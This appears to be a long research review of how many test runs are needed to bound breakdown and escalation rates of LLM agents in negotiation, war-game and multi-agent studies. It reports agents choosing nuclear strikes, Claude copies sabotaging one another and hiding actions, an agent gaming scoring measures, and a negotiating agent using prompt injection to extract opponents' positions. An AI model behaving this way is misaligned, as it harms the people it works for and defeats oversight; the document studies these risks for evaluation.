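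The overall rate of 31% therefore reflects a design in which half the agents are aggressive. If one agent in ten were aggressive and agents met at random, the same results would imply a breakdown rate of about 6%. With one in a hundred, it would be about 0.9%. Nobody knows what proportion of agents in real traffic are aggressive, and all of these trials used one fairly small model, Gemma3-12B. The comparison between fair and aggressive instructions is much more informative than the overall rate.

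In the supply-chain study, 24 of the 2,160 main negotiations reached the ten-round limit without a deal. All 24 were breakdowns, because there were always gains from trade. The agreement rates for each tier of models imply that 23 came from the three oldest or weakest models, one from the middle tier and none from the flagships. The weakest tier reached agreement in 96.8% of its negotiations, but in 19.2% one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This failure was more common than breakdown, and the agreement rate does not measure it.

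TERMS-Bench shows a similar gap between generations. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in it, failed to agree in 47.8% of the runs where a deal was possible. A fixed formula that conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer failed in 7.8%. The other 12 models failed in 0.1% to 4.9% of runs according to the main results table, though the paper's text gives their highest rate as 6.6%.

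Suppose a firm will accept at most one breakdown in 100. Under the exact bound, an agent passes if it has no more than six breakdowns in 1,200 runs. Three of the 13 agents pass: Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro with one breakdown, Gemma-4-31B-IT with two or three, and Gemini-3.1-Pro with three or four. Claude Opus 4.6 fails with about eight, because its upper bound is 1.2%, although its observed rate is only 0.7%. If the limit were one in 1,000, no agent could pass, because even 1,200 runs without a breakdown would not rule out a rate of one in 400.

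Doubao had the fewest breakdowns but was not the best bargainer. It broke down once and captured 52% of the available gain per run, counting failed talks as zero, while GLM-5.1 broke down about 59 times and captured 69%. An objective that weighs gains against breakdowns favors GLM unless each breakdown does additional harm worth more than about 3.4 times the entire gain at stake. A hard limit of 1% on the breakdown rate excludes GLM regardless of how much it gains.

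In a similar case, PieArena tested models with a scaffold, extra software that tracks the state of the talks and plans the next move. With it, Grok-3 rose from fifth to second in the overall ranking, while the share of its negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. The ranking depends on how the two sides split the gains from a deal, and a failed negotiation has no gains to split. Anyone choosing an agent from such a ranking needs to check the deal rate separately.

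PieArena also reports negotiations between business students and GPT-5. Of 144 completed sessions over two scenarios, 11 (7.6%) ended without a deal. When GPT-5 alone negotiated against other models, 3.9% of runs ended without one. The scenarios and instructions differed, so this doesn't show that people are worse at reaching agreement, but it does suggest that failure rates of several percent are ordinary in exercises like these.

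The models in PieArena may be better than average at closing deals, because PieArena selected them partly for that. It started with 326 models and dropped those that could not complete a job negotiation with a verified agreement. It also required each model to walk away every time from a land sale in which no deal was possible. This screening is sensible for a ranking, but it means the breakdown rates apply to models that had already passed a small test of the same skill.

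The deadlock rate in *The Automated but Risky Game* counts talks that reach 30 rounds with neither a deal nor an explicit refusal, which differs slightly from a breakdown rate. At the lowest of the five budgets, the buyer has only 80% of what the product cost the seller, so no price suits both. An agent that haggles for 30 rounds there has wasted computing time but has not missed a deal. The deadlock rate also leaves out some real breakdowns, such as when a buyer with plenty of money refuses a good offer in round three. A breakdown rate would have to count every failure at the three highest budgets, where both sides could gain, and ignore failures at the lowest. At the remaining budget, which equals the seller's cost, the only price both could accept gives the seller no profit.

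In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues scored each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance and found that warm agents reached deals more often. Dominant agents won better terms when they did reach a deal, but had more impasses. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, gives the example of an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

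### Clean records inside the tests

Several groups of agents had no breakdowns, but this does not show that they are safe. The flagship models in the supply-chain test (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) reached agreement in all 720 of their main negotiations. If the three share one breakdown rate, these results rule out a rate above about one in 240. Taken separately, each model has only 240 negotiations, which rule out a rate above one in 80. A group that fails once in 500 negotiations on average would still complete 720 without a breakdown about 24% of the time.

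In the driving study, two fair-minded agents without specialist knowledge of traffic agreed in all 135 trials. Two with that knowledge failed to agree in one of 135 trials. This difference is no reason to prefer agents without the knowledge, since zero failures in 135 trials doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as 2.2%.

PieArena shows that a short record without failures can give no warning of failures under other conditions. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached a verified deal in all 20 of its negotiations with a copy of itself, which rules out failure rates above 14% in that setting. Against other models in other scenarios, 15.7% of its runs ended without a deal. When the researchers added the scaffold to the original test, the model reached a verified deal in only 12 of 20 negotiations, though the agents may have reached some of the eight missing deals and recorded them incorrectly.

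A larger set of runs without failures has the same limitation if the scenarios change. In the consumer-market test, o4-mini never sold below cost at the four higher budgets. With nine buyer models and 50 products, that is about 1,800 runs, enough to rule out a rate above one in 600 for those budgets. At the lowest budget, where buyers pressed hardest for a price the seller could not afford, its overall rate of 0.31% implies about seven sales at a loss, or 1.6% of the runs at that budget. Selling at a loss is a different failure from breakdown, but the same statistics apply. The 1,800 runs were accurate for the budgets they covered but misleading about the lowest one.

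TERMS-Bench also tests whether agents walk away when no deal is possible. In 600 such runs, 12 of the 13 models never reached an agreement, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once. For each of the 12, this rules out a false-agreement rate above one in 200. These runs don't measure how often negotiations break down when a deal is possible, since an agent that refused every offer would also score perfectly.

### Why small designs suit their purpose

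Most of these tests compare average behaviour, and a small number of runs is often enough for that. Every run produces a payoff that helps to estimate the average, while rare breakdowns are absent from almost all runs. In PieArena's job negotiation, GPT-5 reached 19 verified deals in 20 runs and achieved 96% of the largest possible joint gain, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. Pairs of trained students averaged 87%. Those runs were enough to show that GPT-5 did better than the students, but they are also consistent with GPT-5 failing to agree in as many as 22% of negotiations.

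Comparing breakdown rates also takes few runs when breakdowns are common. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, distinguishing a breakdown rate of 60% from one of 30% takes about 40 runs of each condition. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. The difference between aggressive and fair-minded agents in the driving study is so large that 15 trials of each would probably have revealed it. Hammond and colleagues needed only 40 simulations of each arrangement to show the effect of mismatched driving rules.

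Vaccaro and colleagues modelled the MIT competition on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. In those tournaments, strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Both competitions aim to show which strategies do well on average across many opponents. The result of any single pairing doesn't matter, so it makes sense to use the runs on new opponents instead of replaying the same match.

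That variety also helps in the search for rare failures, because the entrants thought of tactics that the organisers had not. One of the agents that did best at claiming value got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message so that the other side's model follows them. A simulator with a fixed set of counterparts, such as TERMS-Bench, would include this tactic only if someone had added it.

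With a fixed counterpart, it is also easier to tell which side caused a breakdown than in a negotiation between two LLMs. In TERMS-Bench, a formula determines the simulated party's prices and when it accepts or leaves, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. The simulated party may leave only after several rounds, and only if the agent's latest offer is beyond its limit. When talks fail although a deal was possible, the researchers can therefore trace the failure to the agent under test. However, the measured breakdown rate applies to counterparts who never leave when the agent's latest offer is within their limit, and real counterparts might.

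These tests will become less informative about breakdown as agents improve. Agreement is already so common in TERMS-Bench that the simple formula conceding 30% of the remaining distance with each offer has the same agreement rate as the best LLM, 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues also built a harder version from the price histories of 831 Amazon products, in which the range of possible agreement is about a tenth as wide relative to the prices on offer. It has 100 runs per kind of scenario, enough to rule out a breakdown rate above 3% if none of them breaks down. A harder test raises the breakdown rate to a level that a few hundred runs can measure, but the rate in ordinary scenarios remains unknown.

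### Failures that the rules leave out

The breakdowns measured so far are all failures to agree, and the tests give usable estimates of deadlock rates from about 0.1% to nearly 70%. They can't estimate how often agents would commit sabotage or carry out threats, because the rules don't allow either, so even a million runs without a failure would put a very tight limit only on the deadlock rate. In TERMS-Bench, an agent can only make, accept or reject an offer. In the supply-chain study, both sides get zero if talks fail. In the driving study, a formula divides the road, and the study's example of a threat is an agent planning to raise its own claim.

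The test settings are also simpler than real ones. The supply-chain researchers deliberately left out the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that companies put around purchasing agents. Those controls might prevent some bad outcomes and cause some extra delays, so the breakdown rate in use could be higher or lower than the one they measured. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that their competition had only one-off negotiations. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would refuse to deal with a regular trading partner that had cheated it before.

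## What escalation and conflict simulations can rule out

Researchers can measure how often agents carry out threats or sabotage one another only in settings whose rules allow it. Most have used war games, in which LLMs lead or advise states in a crisis. One experiment instead gave agents incompatible jobs on a shared machine. These simulations produce plenty of escalation, but they contain few independent runs and put agents under pressures that may be rare in ordinary use.

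### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, giving 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side got there |
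|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21 of 21 |
| Tactical nuclear use, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% | 20 of 21 |
| Strategic nuclear threat, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% | 16 of 21 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 of 21 |

Each percentage is a share of a model's 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice. The tactical row includes every choice from the first nuclear strike upwards. Two of the higher options are only threats, so a side could be counted in this row without firing a nuclear weapon.

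All-out nuclear war happened in three games, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, the simulation replaced a nuclear-level choice by GPT-5.2 with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to imitate accidents. Counting all three games, the observed rate is 14% and the upper confidence bound is 33%. Counting only the deliberate choice, the rate is 5% and the bound is 21%. The higher figures partly reflect the accident probability, which Payne set at 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level choice.

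Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest option any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7%. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. But with no concessions in 21 games, a model could still concede something in up to 13% of games.

Treating the 329 turns as separate trials would give a bound of 0.9% per turn, but the turns aren't independent. Each model sees its opponent's last five moves, and a major betrayal stays in its memory for longer, so one hostile act can affect the rest of a game. Long games also have disproportionate weight, with two 40-turn games supplying about a quarter of all the turns. In one of them, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Those 40 turns are closer to one observation of a quiet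 pairing than to 40 observations of crisis behaviour.

The rules also discouraged concessions. Territory moved towards whichever side acted more aggressively, so a model that conceded would usually have lost ground, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, no settlement could score better than fighting for both sides. A nuclear war in this game is therefore a bargaining breakdown only if the tester also counts the destruction as a loss.

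Payne describes Claude as keeping a bright line because it often threatened to destroy cities but never did so in its 13 games. A model that started an all-out war in one game out of ten would still get through 13 games without starting one about 25% of the time.

### Ten runs at a time

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated a war game that Rivera and colleagues had published in 2024. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, all now several generations old. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. Runs started from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model was prone to sudden escalation, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons.

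Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times. That was enough to show that escalation was common, but ten runs without a nuclear strike would rule out only strike rates above 26%.

Elbaum and Panter kept the eight nations, the 14 days and the ten runs, but used only the neutral start and a single small model, Mistral-7B. They chose it because it had little safety training, which they expected to make escalation harder to control. They varied the temperature and added short instructions to the prompt. Each action in the war game has a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76.

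With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero. Without it, each nation had taken an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total over the ten runs. If those six all occurred in just two runs, which is plausible because one strike can lead to another, the model without the instruction would still produce ten runs without a nuclear action about 11% of the time. The fall in the average score is much better evidence that the instruction helped, although using such scores to predict rarer events requires further assumptions.

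The paper concludes that calls to restrict LLMs in national security work are premature. Its results do show that simple changes can make a model less aggressive on average. But ten runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%, and far lower rates matter for a decision about nuclear weapons.

### The same question five times

Researchers can get more runs by replacing the long game with a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has 76 escalation scenarios in which a model advises a state on what to do next. The model picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers turned these scenarios into 5,916 prompts by changing which state the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models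 five times, with the options in random order.

The five answers were identical for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. That share was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

One answer per prompt would still give a fair estimate of the average rate, but it wouldn't show which prompts can produce nuclear answers. DeepSeek chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use about 20% of the time, and 78% of those answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A tester who asked each question once might wrongly conclude that a fixed fifth of the scenarios were dangerous, when a second round of testing would produce a noticeably different list. If a model chooses a nuclear option in one out of five answers to a prompt, a single answer has an 80% chance of missing it.

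Five answers can also be too few to reveal that a prompt gets mixed answers. A prompt that draws a nuclear answer 10% of the time has a 59% chance of drawing none in five attempts, and five non-nuclear answers are consistent with a rate as high as 45%. The true share of prompts with mixed answers is therefore probably higher than 24%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in 29,580 answers. If the answers were independent, this would rule out a rate above about one in 9,900. But they come from only 76 scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario are correlated. Counted by scenario, the results don't rule out that Claude would choose nuclear use with some regularity in up to 3.9% of scenarios of this kind.

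The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The researchers note that some of this difference may be strategically appropriate, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

### Changing only the language

The rate can change even when the situation stays the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise one of two nations on the last move of a board game. Only that nation has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory with no possible retaliation. The nation is losing badly in one scenario, level with its opponent in another and already winning in a third. Each model faced each scenario 30 times in each of four languages.

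When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched from a level position in 90 runs across English, Japanese and French, but it launched in 30% of runs in Portuguese. The 90 runs can therefore rule out a launch rate above 3.3% only for those three languages.

A further test on Sonnet, in the scenario where its side was winning, suggests that the language it reasons in matters more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself also had a large effect, because Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs when given the English prompt without it.

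Claude Opus 4.6 translated the original prompts, so small differences in wording may explain part of the main result. They can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the prompt stayed in English in that comparison. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. For the other four, a launch rate measured in English may be far too high or far too low for users who write in another language.

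### Three agents on one machine

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of a Claude model on a shared machine. Each copy was told to rewrite the same program, but in a different programming language from the others. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

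All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work, lock one another out and hide what they were doing. This conflict is closer to a bargaining breakdown than the war games are. The three agents could have avoided it by stopping to ask a human to choose a language.

Anthropic sorts the episodes by how they ended. In a truce, all three agents agree on a way to stop. In a settlement by force, one agent locks out the others. In a settlement by passivity, all but one give up. Some episodes never settle. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

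For Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes is about 118 truces, which leaves two that ended another way. The observed rate of other endings is 1.7%, and the exact upper bound is 5.2%. A count of 117 truces would also round to 98%, and the bound would then be 6.3%. Even if all 120 episodes had ended in truces, the upper bound would have been 2.5%.

Counting any sabotage as a breakdown would give a much higher rate. Anthropic doesn't give the exact share of episodes with sabotage, but says that it saw these turf wars consistently and that every model took part. If even half of the Mythos 5 episodes included sabotage, the breakdown rate would be at least 50%, about 30 times the rate based on endings.

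Some Mythos 5 episodes fall between the two counts. In these, one agent won by locking out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Judged by their endings, these episodes are successes, but the machine's owner might disagree, especially if the sabotage had destroyed work or interrupted a service. This is another reason to record severity separately from the ending.

A truce also doesn't mean that every owner got what they wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up their assignments, so two of the three instructions were never carried out. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. A scoring rule based on truces still counts this as a peaceful settlement.

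### Rates given provocation

All these researchers built scenarios that were likely to cause conflict, which makes sense because people learn little about how conflicts start from a simulation in which nothing happens. Their results therefore give the probability of breakdown in situations that already push agents towards it.

In one scenario of Payne's tournament, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another included a warning of the regime's destruction and a statement that all options must be considered. Some scenarios also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, compared with one in six without. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

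GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | Event counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers one question as an adviser | Chooses nuclear use | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne | Leads a state through a long crisis | Reaches the tactical nuclear level or higher | 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | Makes the last move, when a launch wins without retaliation | Launches | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

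Part of the gap exists because a game contains many choices. But at 0.01% per choice, even a 40-turn game would include nuclear use only about 0.4% of the time, so the rest must come from differences in the situations and in what each study counted. Neither the three figures nor their average is GPT-5.2's general rate of nuclear escalation.

To turn a rate given provocation into a deployment rate, a tester needs to know how often deployed agents meet that provocation. Let r be the share of encounters that contain it, b₁ the breakdown rate with it and b₀ the breakdown rate without it. The overall rate is

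b = r·b₁ + (1 − r)·b₀.

Suppose one shared task in 10,000 gives agents incompatible instructions, and conflict never occurs otherwise. At the 1.7% rate from the Mythos 5 endings, about 1.7 tasks in a million would end in breakdown. If sabotage counts as breakdown and occurs in half of the provoked episodes, the figure is 50 in a million. Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, so the true share of tasks that provoke conflict is not zero, but the experiment can't be used to estimate it.

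Splitting the rate in this way could save a lot of testing. Suppose a firm wants to show with 95% confidence that at most one task in 10,000 ends in conflict. Because it will combine two bounds, it needs each at 97.5% confidence. At that level, two bad endings in 120 episodes put b₁ below 5.9%. The firm then has to show that r is below about one in 590, which it could do by checking about 2,170 randomly chosen tasks and finding no incompatible instructions. Testing the overall rate directly would take about 30,000 runs, none of them ending in conflict.

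Most of that saving comes from assuming that b₀ is zero. If agents sometimes start a conflict unprovoked, the firm also has to show that this is rarer than one in 10,000, which again takes about 30,000 runs. The real provocations also have to resemble those in the test. Two agents with different owners and a disputed payment might behave quite differently from three copies of one model on a shared machine.

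A firm that doesn't know r could instead assume that provocation always makes conflict more likely. The 5.2% bound from the provoked runs would then cover ordinary encounters too, although it is far too high for most purposes. This assumption is also uncertain. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched 3 times out of 30 when its side was losing badly and 10 times out of 30 when the sides were level, although the losing side had more reason to launch. With so few runs the difference may be chance, but it suggests that an agent may not be most likely to escalate in the scenario a designer considers most provocative.

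## Why many runs can carry little information

Testers tend to replay old bargaining scenarios because writing a new one takes work, while replaying one takes only computing time. But the sample sizes worked out earlier assume independent runs. Replays of one scenario are not independent, because they share whatever makes that scenario safe or dangerous. The same is true of the repeated answers that Jensen and colleagues collected on nuclear crises.

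Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and has the agents play each one 30 times, for 3,000 runs in total. Breakdown is certain in one scenario in 1,000 and never happens in the rest, so the overall breakdown rate is one in 1,000. The tester will see no breakdowns if none of the 100 scenarios is a dangerous one, which has a probability of 0.999^100, or about 90%. With 3,000 different scenarios, each played once, that probability would fall to 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

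In the remaining 10% of cases, the smaller set of scenarios includes a single dangerous one, which produces 30 breakdowns. The observed rate is then 1%, ten times the true rate.

### The effective number of runs

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Their standard correction comes from Leslie Kish, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated questions:

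design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. In the earlier notation, r = Var[b(s)]/Var(X). The total number of runs divided by the design effect is the effective number of runs, the number of independent runs that would give the same information. With m = 30 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 3,000 runs give as much information as about 440 independent runs.

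| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Breakdown rate ruled out if all 3,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1,224 | above 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | above 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | above 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | above 3% |

The figures in the last column are slightly too conservative. If the dangerous scenarios each fail 20% of the time and the others never do, r is about 0.2, but a set of runs with no failures is as informative as 500 independent runs.

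When breakdowns are rare, r is roughly the probability that a scenario that has broken down once will break down again when replayed. A tester can therefore estimate r by replaying the scenarios that broke down, but only if some have. If none have, clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for groups of related questions, don't help either, because they are zero when every run has the same score. The tester then has to assume a value for r or take the worst case, r = 1, and count scenarios instead of runs. In the worst case, a limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 different scenarios, however often the agents replay each one.

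In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents two sets of research and reasoning tasks, usually running each task 64 times. The correlation between runs of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At those two values, 3,000 runs of 100 scenarios would carry only as much information as about 306 and 128 independent runs, respectively. On one of the two sets, the correlation was higher for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4o at every level of difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means that an agent behaves consistently, but it also means that replaying the same scenario adds less information when trying to bound a rare failure. These figures describe ordinary success and failure, and the correlation for rare breakdowns could be quite different.

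Other tests found a lot of variation between replays. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) recorded 18,240 attempts at four scientific tasks, and about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 setups. The overall score in a single setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. One agent solved 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it solved about 37% of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

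Negotiation outcomes can be much more uniform. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided whatever was unresolved. When the agents kept no notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. Those runs covered 21 combinations of model, scenario and reasoning mode, with 15 runs each, and in 20 of the combinations every run ended the same way. When Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 agents kept short running notes on concessions and open issues, 84 of 90 runs ended in agreement. The parties have no numerical payoffs, so we can't tell how many of the failures were breakdowns in the strict sense.

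Andric's transcripts also show that varied conversations are not evidence of independent outcomes. In one electricity-rationing scenario, DeepSeek's agents with reasoning switched on took a different path in each of 15 runs and softened their positions in 93% of them, yet every run ended without agreement. A tester who read a few of these transcripts could easily think the replays covered a wide range of outcomes.

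### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

For n scenarios played m times each, the variance of the estimated breakdown rate is

Var[b(s)]/n + E[b(s)(1 − b(s))]/(nm).

If the total number of runs nm is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only adding scenarios can shrink the first. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. If adding scenarios takes no extra money or effort, the best design is to run each scenario once.

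In practice, someone has to write and check each scenario. If a new scenario costs c and a run costs k, the most efficient number of repeats is

m = √[(c/k) · (1 − r)/r].

Suppose a scenario costs as much as 20 runs and r is 0.2. The formula then gives about nine repeats per scenario. The original design of 100 scenarios with 30 repeats each costs as much as 5,000 runs. The same money would pay for 172 scenarios with nine repeats each. This design has about half as many runs, but it raises the effective number from 440 to about 600.

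Repeats also show which scenarios are dangerous, as they did in the nuclear benchmark. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it instead chose words at random in the usual way, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

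Replays can differ even at temperature zero, although in theory they should be identical, in which case r would be 1 and repeats would add no information. Small differences in how the hardware handles requests can change a word, and the rest of the run then takes a different course. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Temperature can also change the rate itself. One of their agents solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a breakdown rate measured at zero may not apply to an agent deployed at another temperature.

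Repeating runs at a higher temperature does not guarantee new information either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Three of the four models cooperated in every round of all ten replays, so for those models the replays after the first added practically no information.

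### Copies that act alike

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 LLMs open-ended tasks such as naming a city. When matching another player's answer earned a reward, two copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When only different answers earned a reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

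This similarity can prevent or cause breakdown, depending on the situation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that it helps copies in games where both players should do the same thing and hurts them where they should do different things. For example, when two identical driving agents meet where lanes merge, one needs to go and the other needs to wait. If both choose the same move, they get stuck or collide.

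Anthropic reports similar behaviour in larger groups. When agents on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

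This kind of dependence doesn't change the average breakdown rate, but it makes breakdowns cluster. Suppose 1,000 deployed copies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down today. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one breakdown and almost no chance of more than ten. If they all face the same situation and respond identically, there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 at once. The expected number is one in both cases. An owner who can tolerate a few failed negotiations but not 1,000 in one day needs to estimate the correlation as well as the rate.

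The same problem affects simulations with many agents. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much information a group pools when its members read one another's messages. In its simplified mathematical model, if nearly all the agents attend to the same prominent source, the group's joint opinion can be worth eight independent opinions or fewer, however many agents there are. The theorem is about beliefs rather than failures to reach agreement, but it is a good reason to count a simulated market of 1,000 agents as one run.

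Testing models from several providers gives less information than it would if the models failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A tester who sees no breakdowns with five providers' models therefore has fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. A monitor from another provider is likewise not fully independent of the agent it watches.

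### Pairings

A breakdown rate belongs to a pair of agents, so each new model adds many pairings to test. Thirteen models can fill the roles of buyer and seller in 169 ways, counting each model against itself. Setting an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the breakdown rate would take 2,995 clean runs for each pairing, or about 506,000 in total. Different setups of the same model add still more pairings. Wiedmann and colleagues varied what their agent knew, how it reasoned, how it checked its work, how long it had and which size of model it used, which gave 432 versions. Two such agents can be paired in 186,624 ways. What the agent knew mattered more than the size of the model, so ignoring setups could miss the most important differences.

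Testing each model only against itself takes fewer runs, but it can miss breakdowns between different models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested all 12 ordered pairings of their four models in four games and three reasoning modes, ten times each. Without step-by-step reasoning, the three larger models cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma, both with themselves and with one another. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected, and every pairing that included it ended in mutual defection. There was no sign of this in 30 self-play games among the larger models.

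*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared self-play with mixed play for 16 models. Most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, so for most models a self-play test gives a best-case estimate of cooperation. For some newer models, self-play would reveal the lack of cooperation immediately. *CoopEval* (2026) tested every match-up among a group of recent models and found that all of them defected throughout in social dilemmas with no added mechanism to support cooperation.

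Testers who need only the population average can draw a new pairing at random for each of the 2,995 runs instead of testing the full grid.

### The same scenario in different words

A request's wording, like its language, can change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to every version. Rewording often changed that chance by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, roughly once in a million attempts, but it gave one 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

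If users were equally likely to choose any of those 25 wordings, that one alone would bring the average rate to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original. A thousand runs with the original wording would almost certainly include no failures. These were single requests to small models, and nobody has shown that negotiations are equally sensitive. But a negotiation contains many messages, and the wording of any of them could affect the outcome.

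Games provide closer evidence. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and described the game neutrally, average cooperation by the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, although the payoffs had the same structure. A company that tested its agents on a textbook dilemma would have learned how they respond to the word "Cooperate", which may never appear in a real contract dispute.

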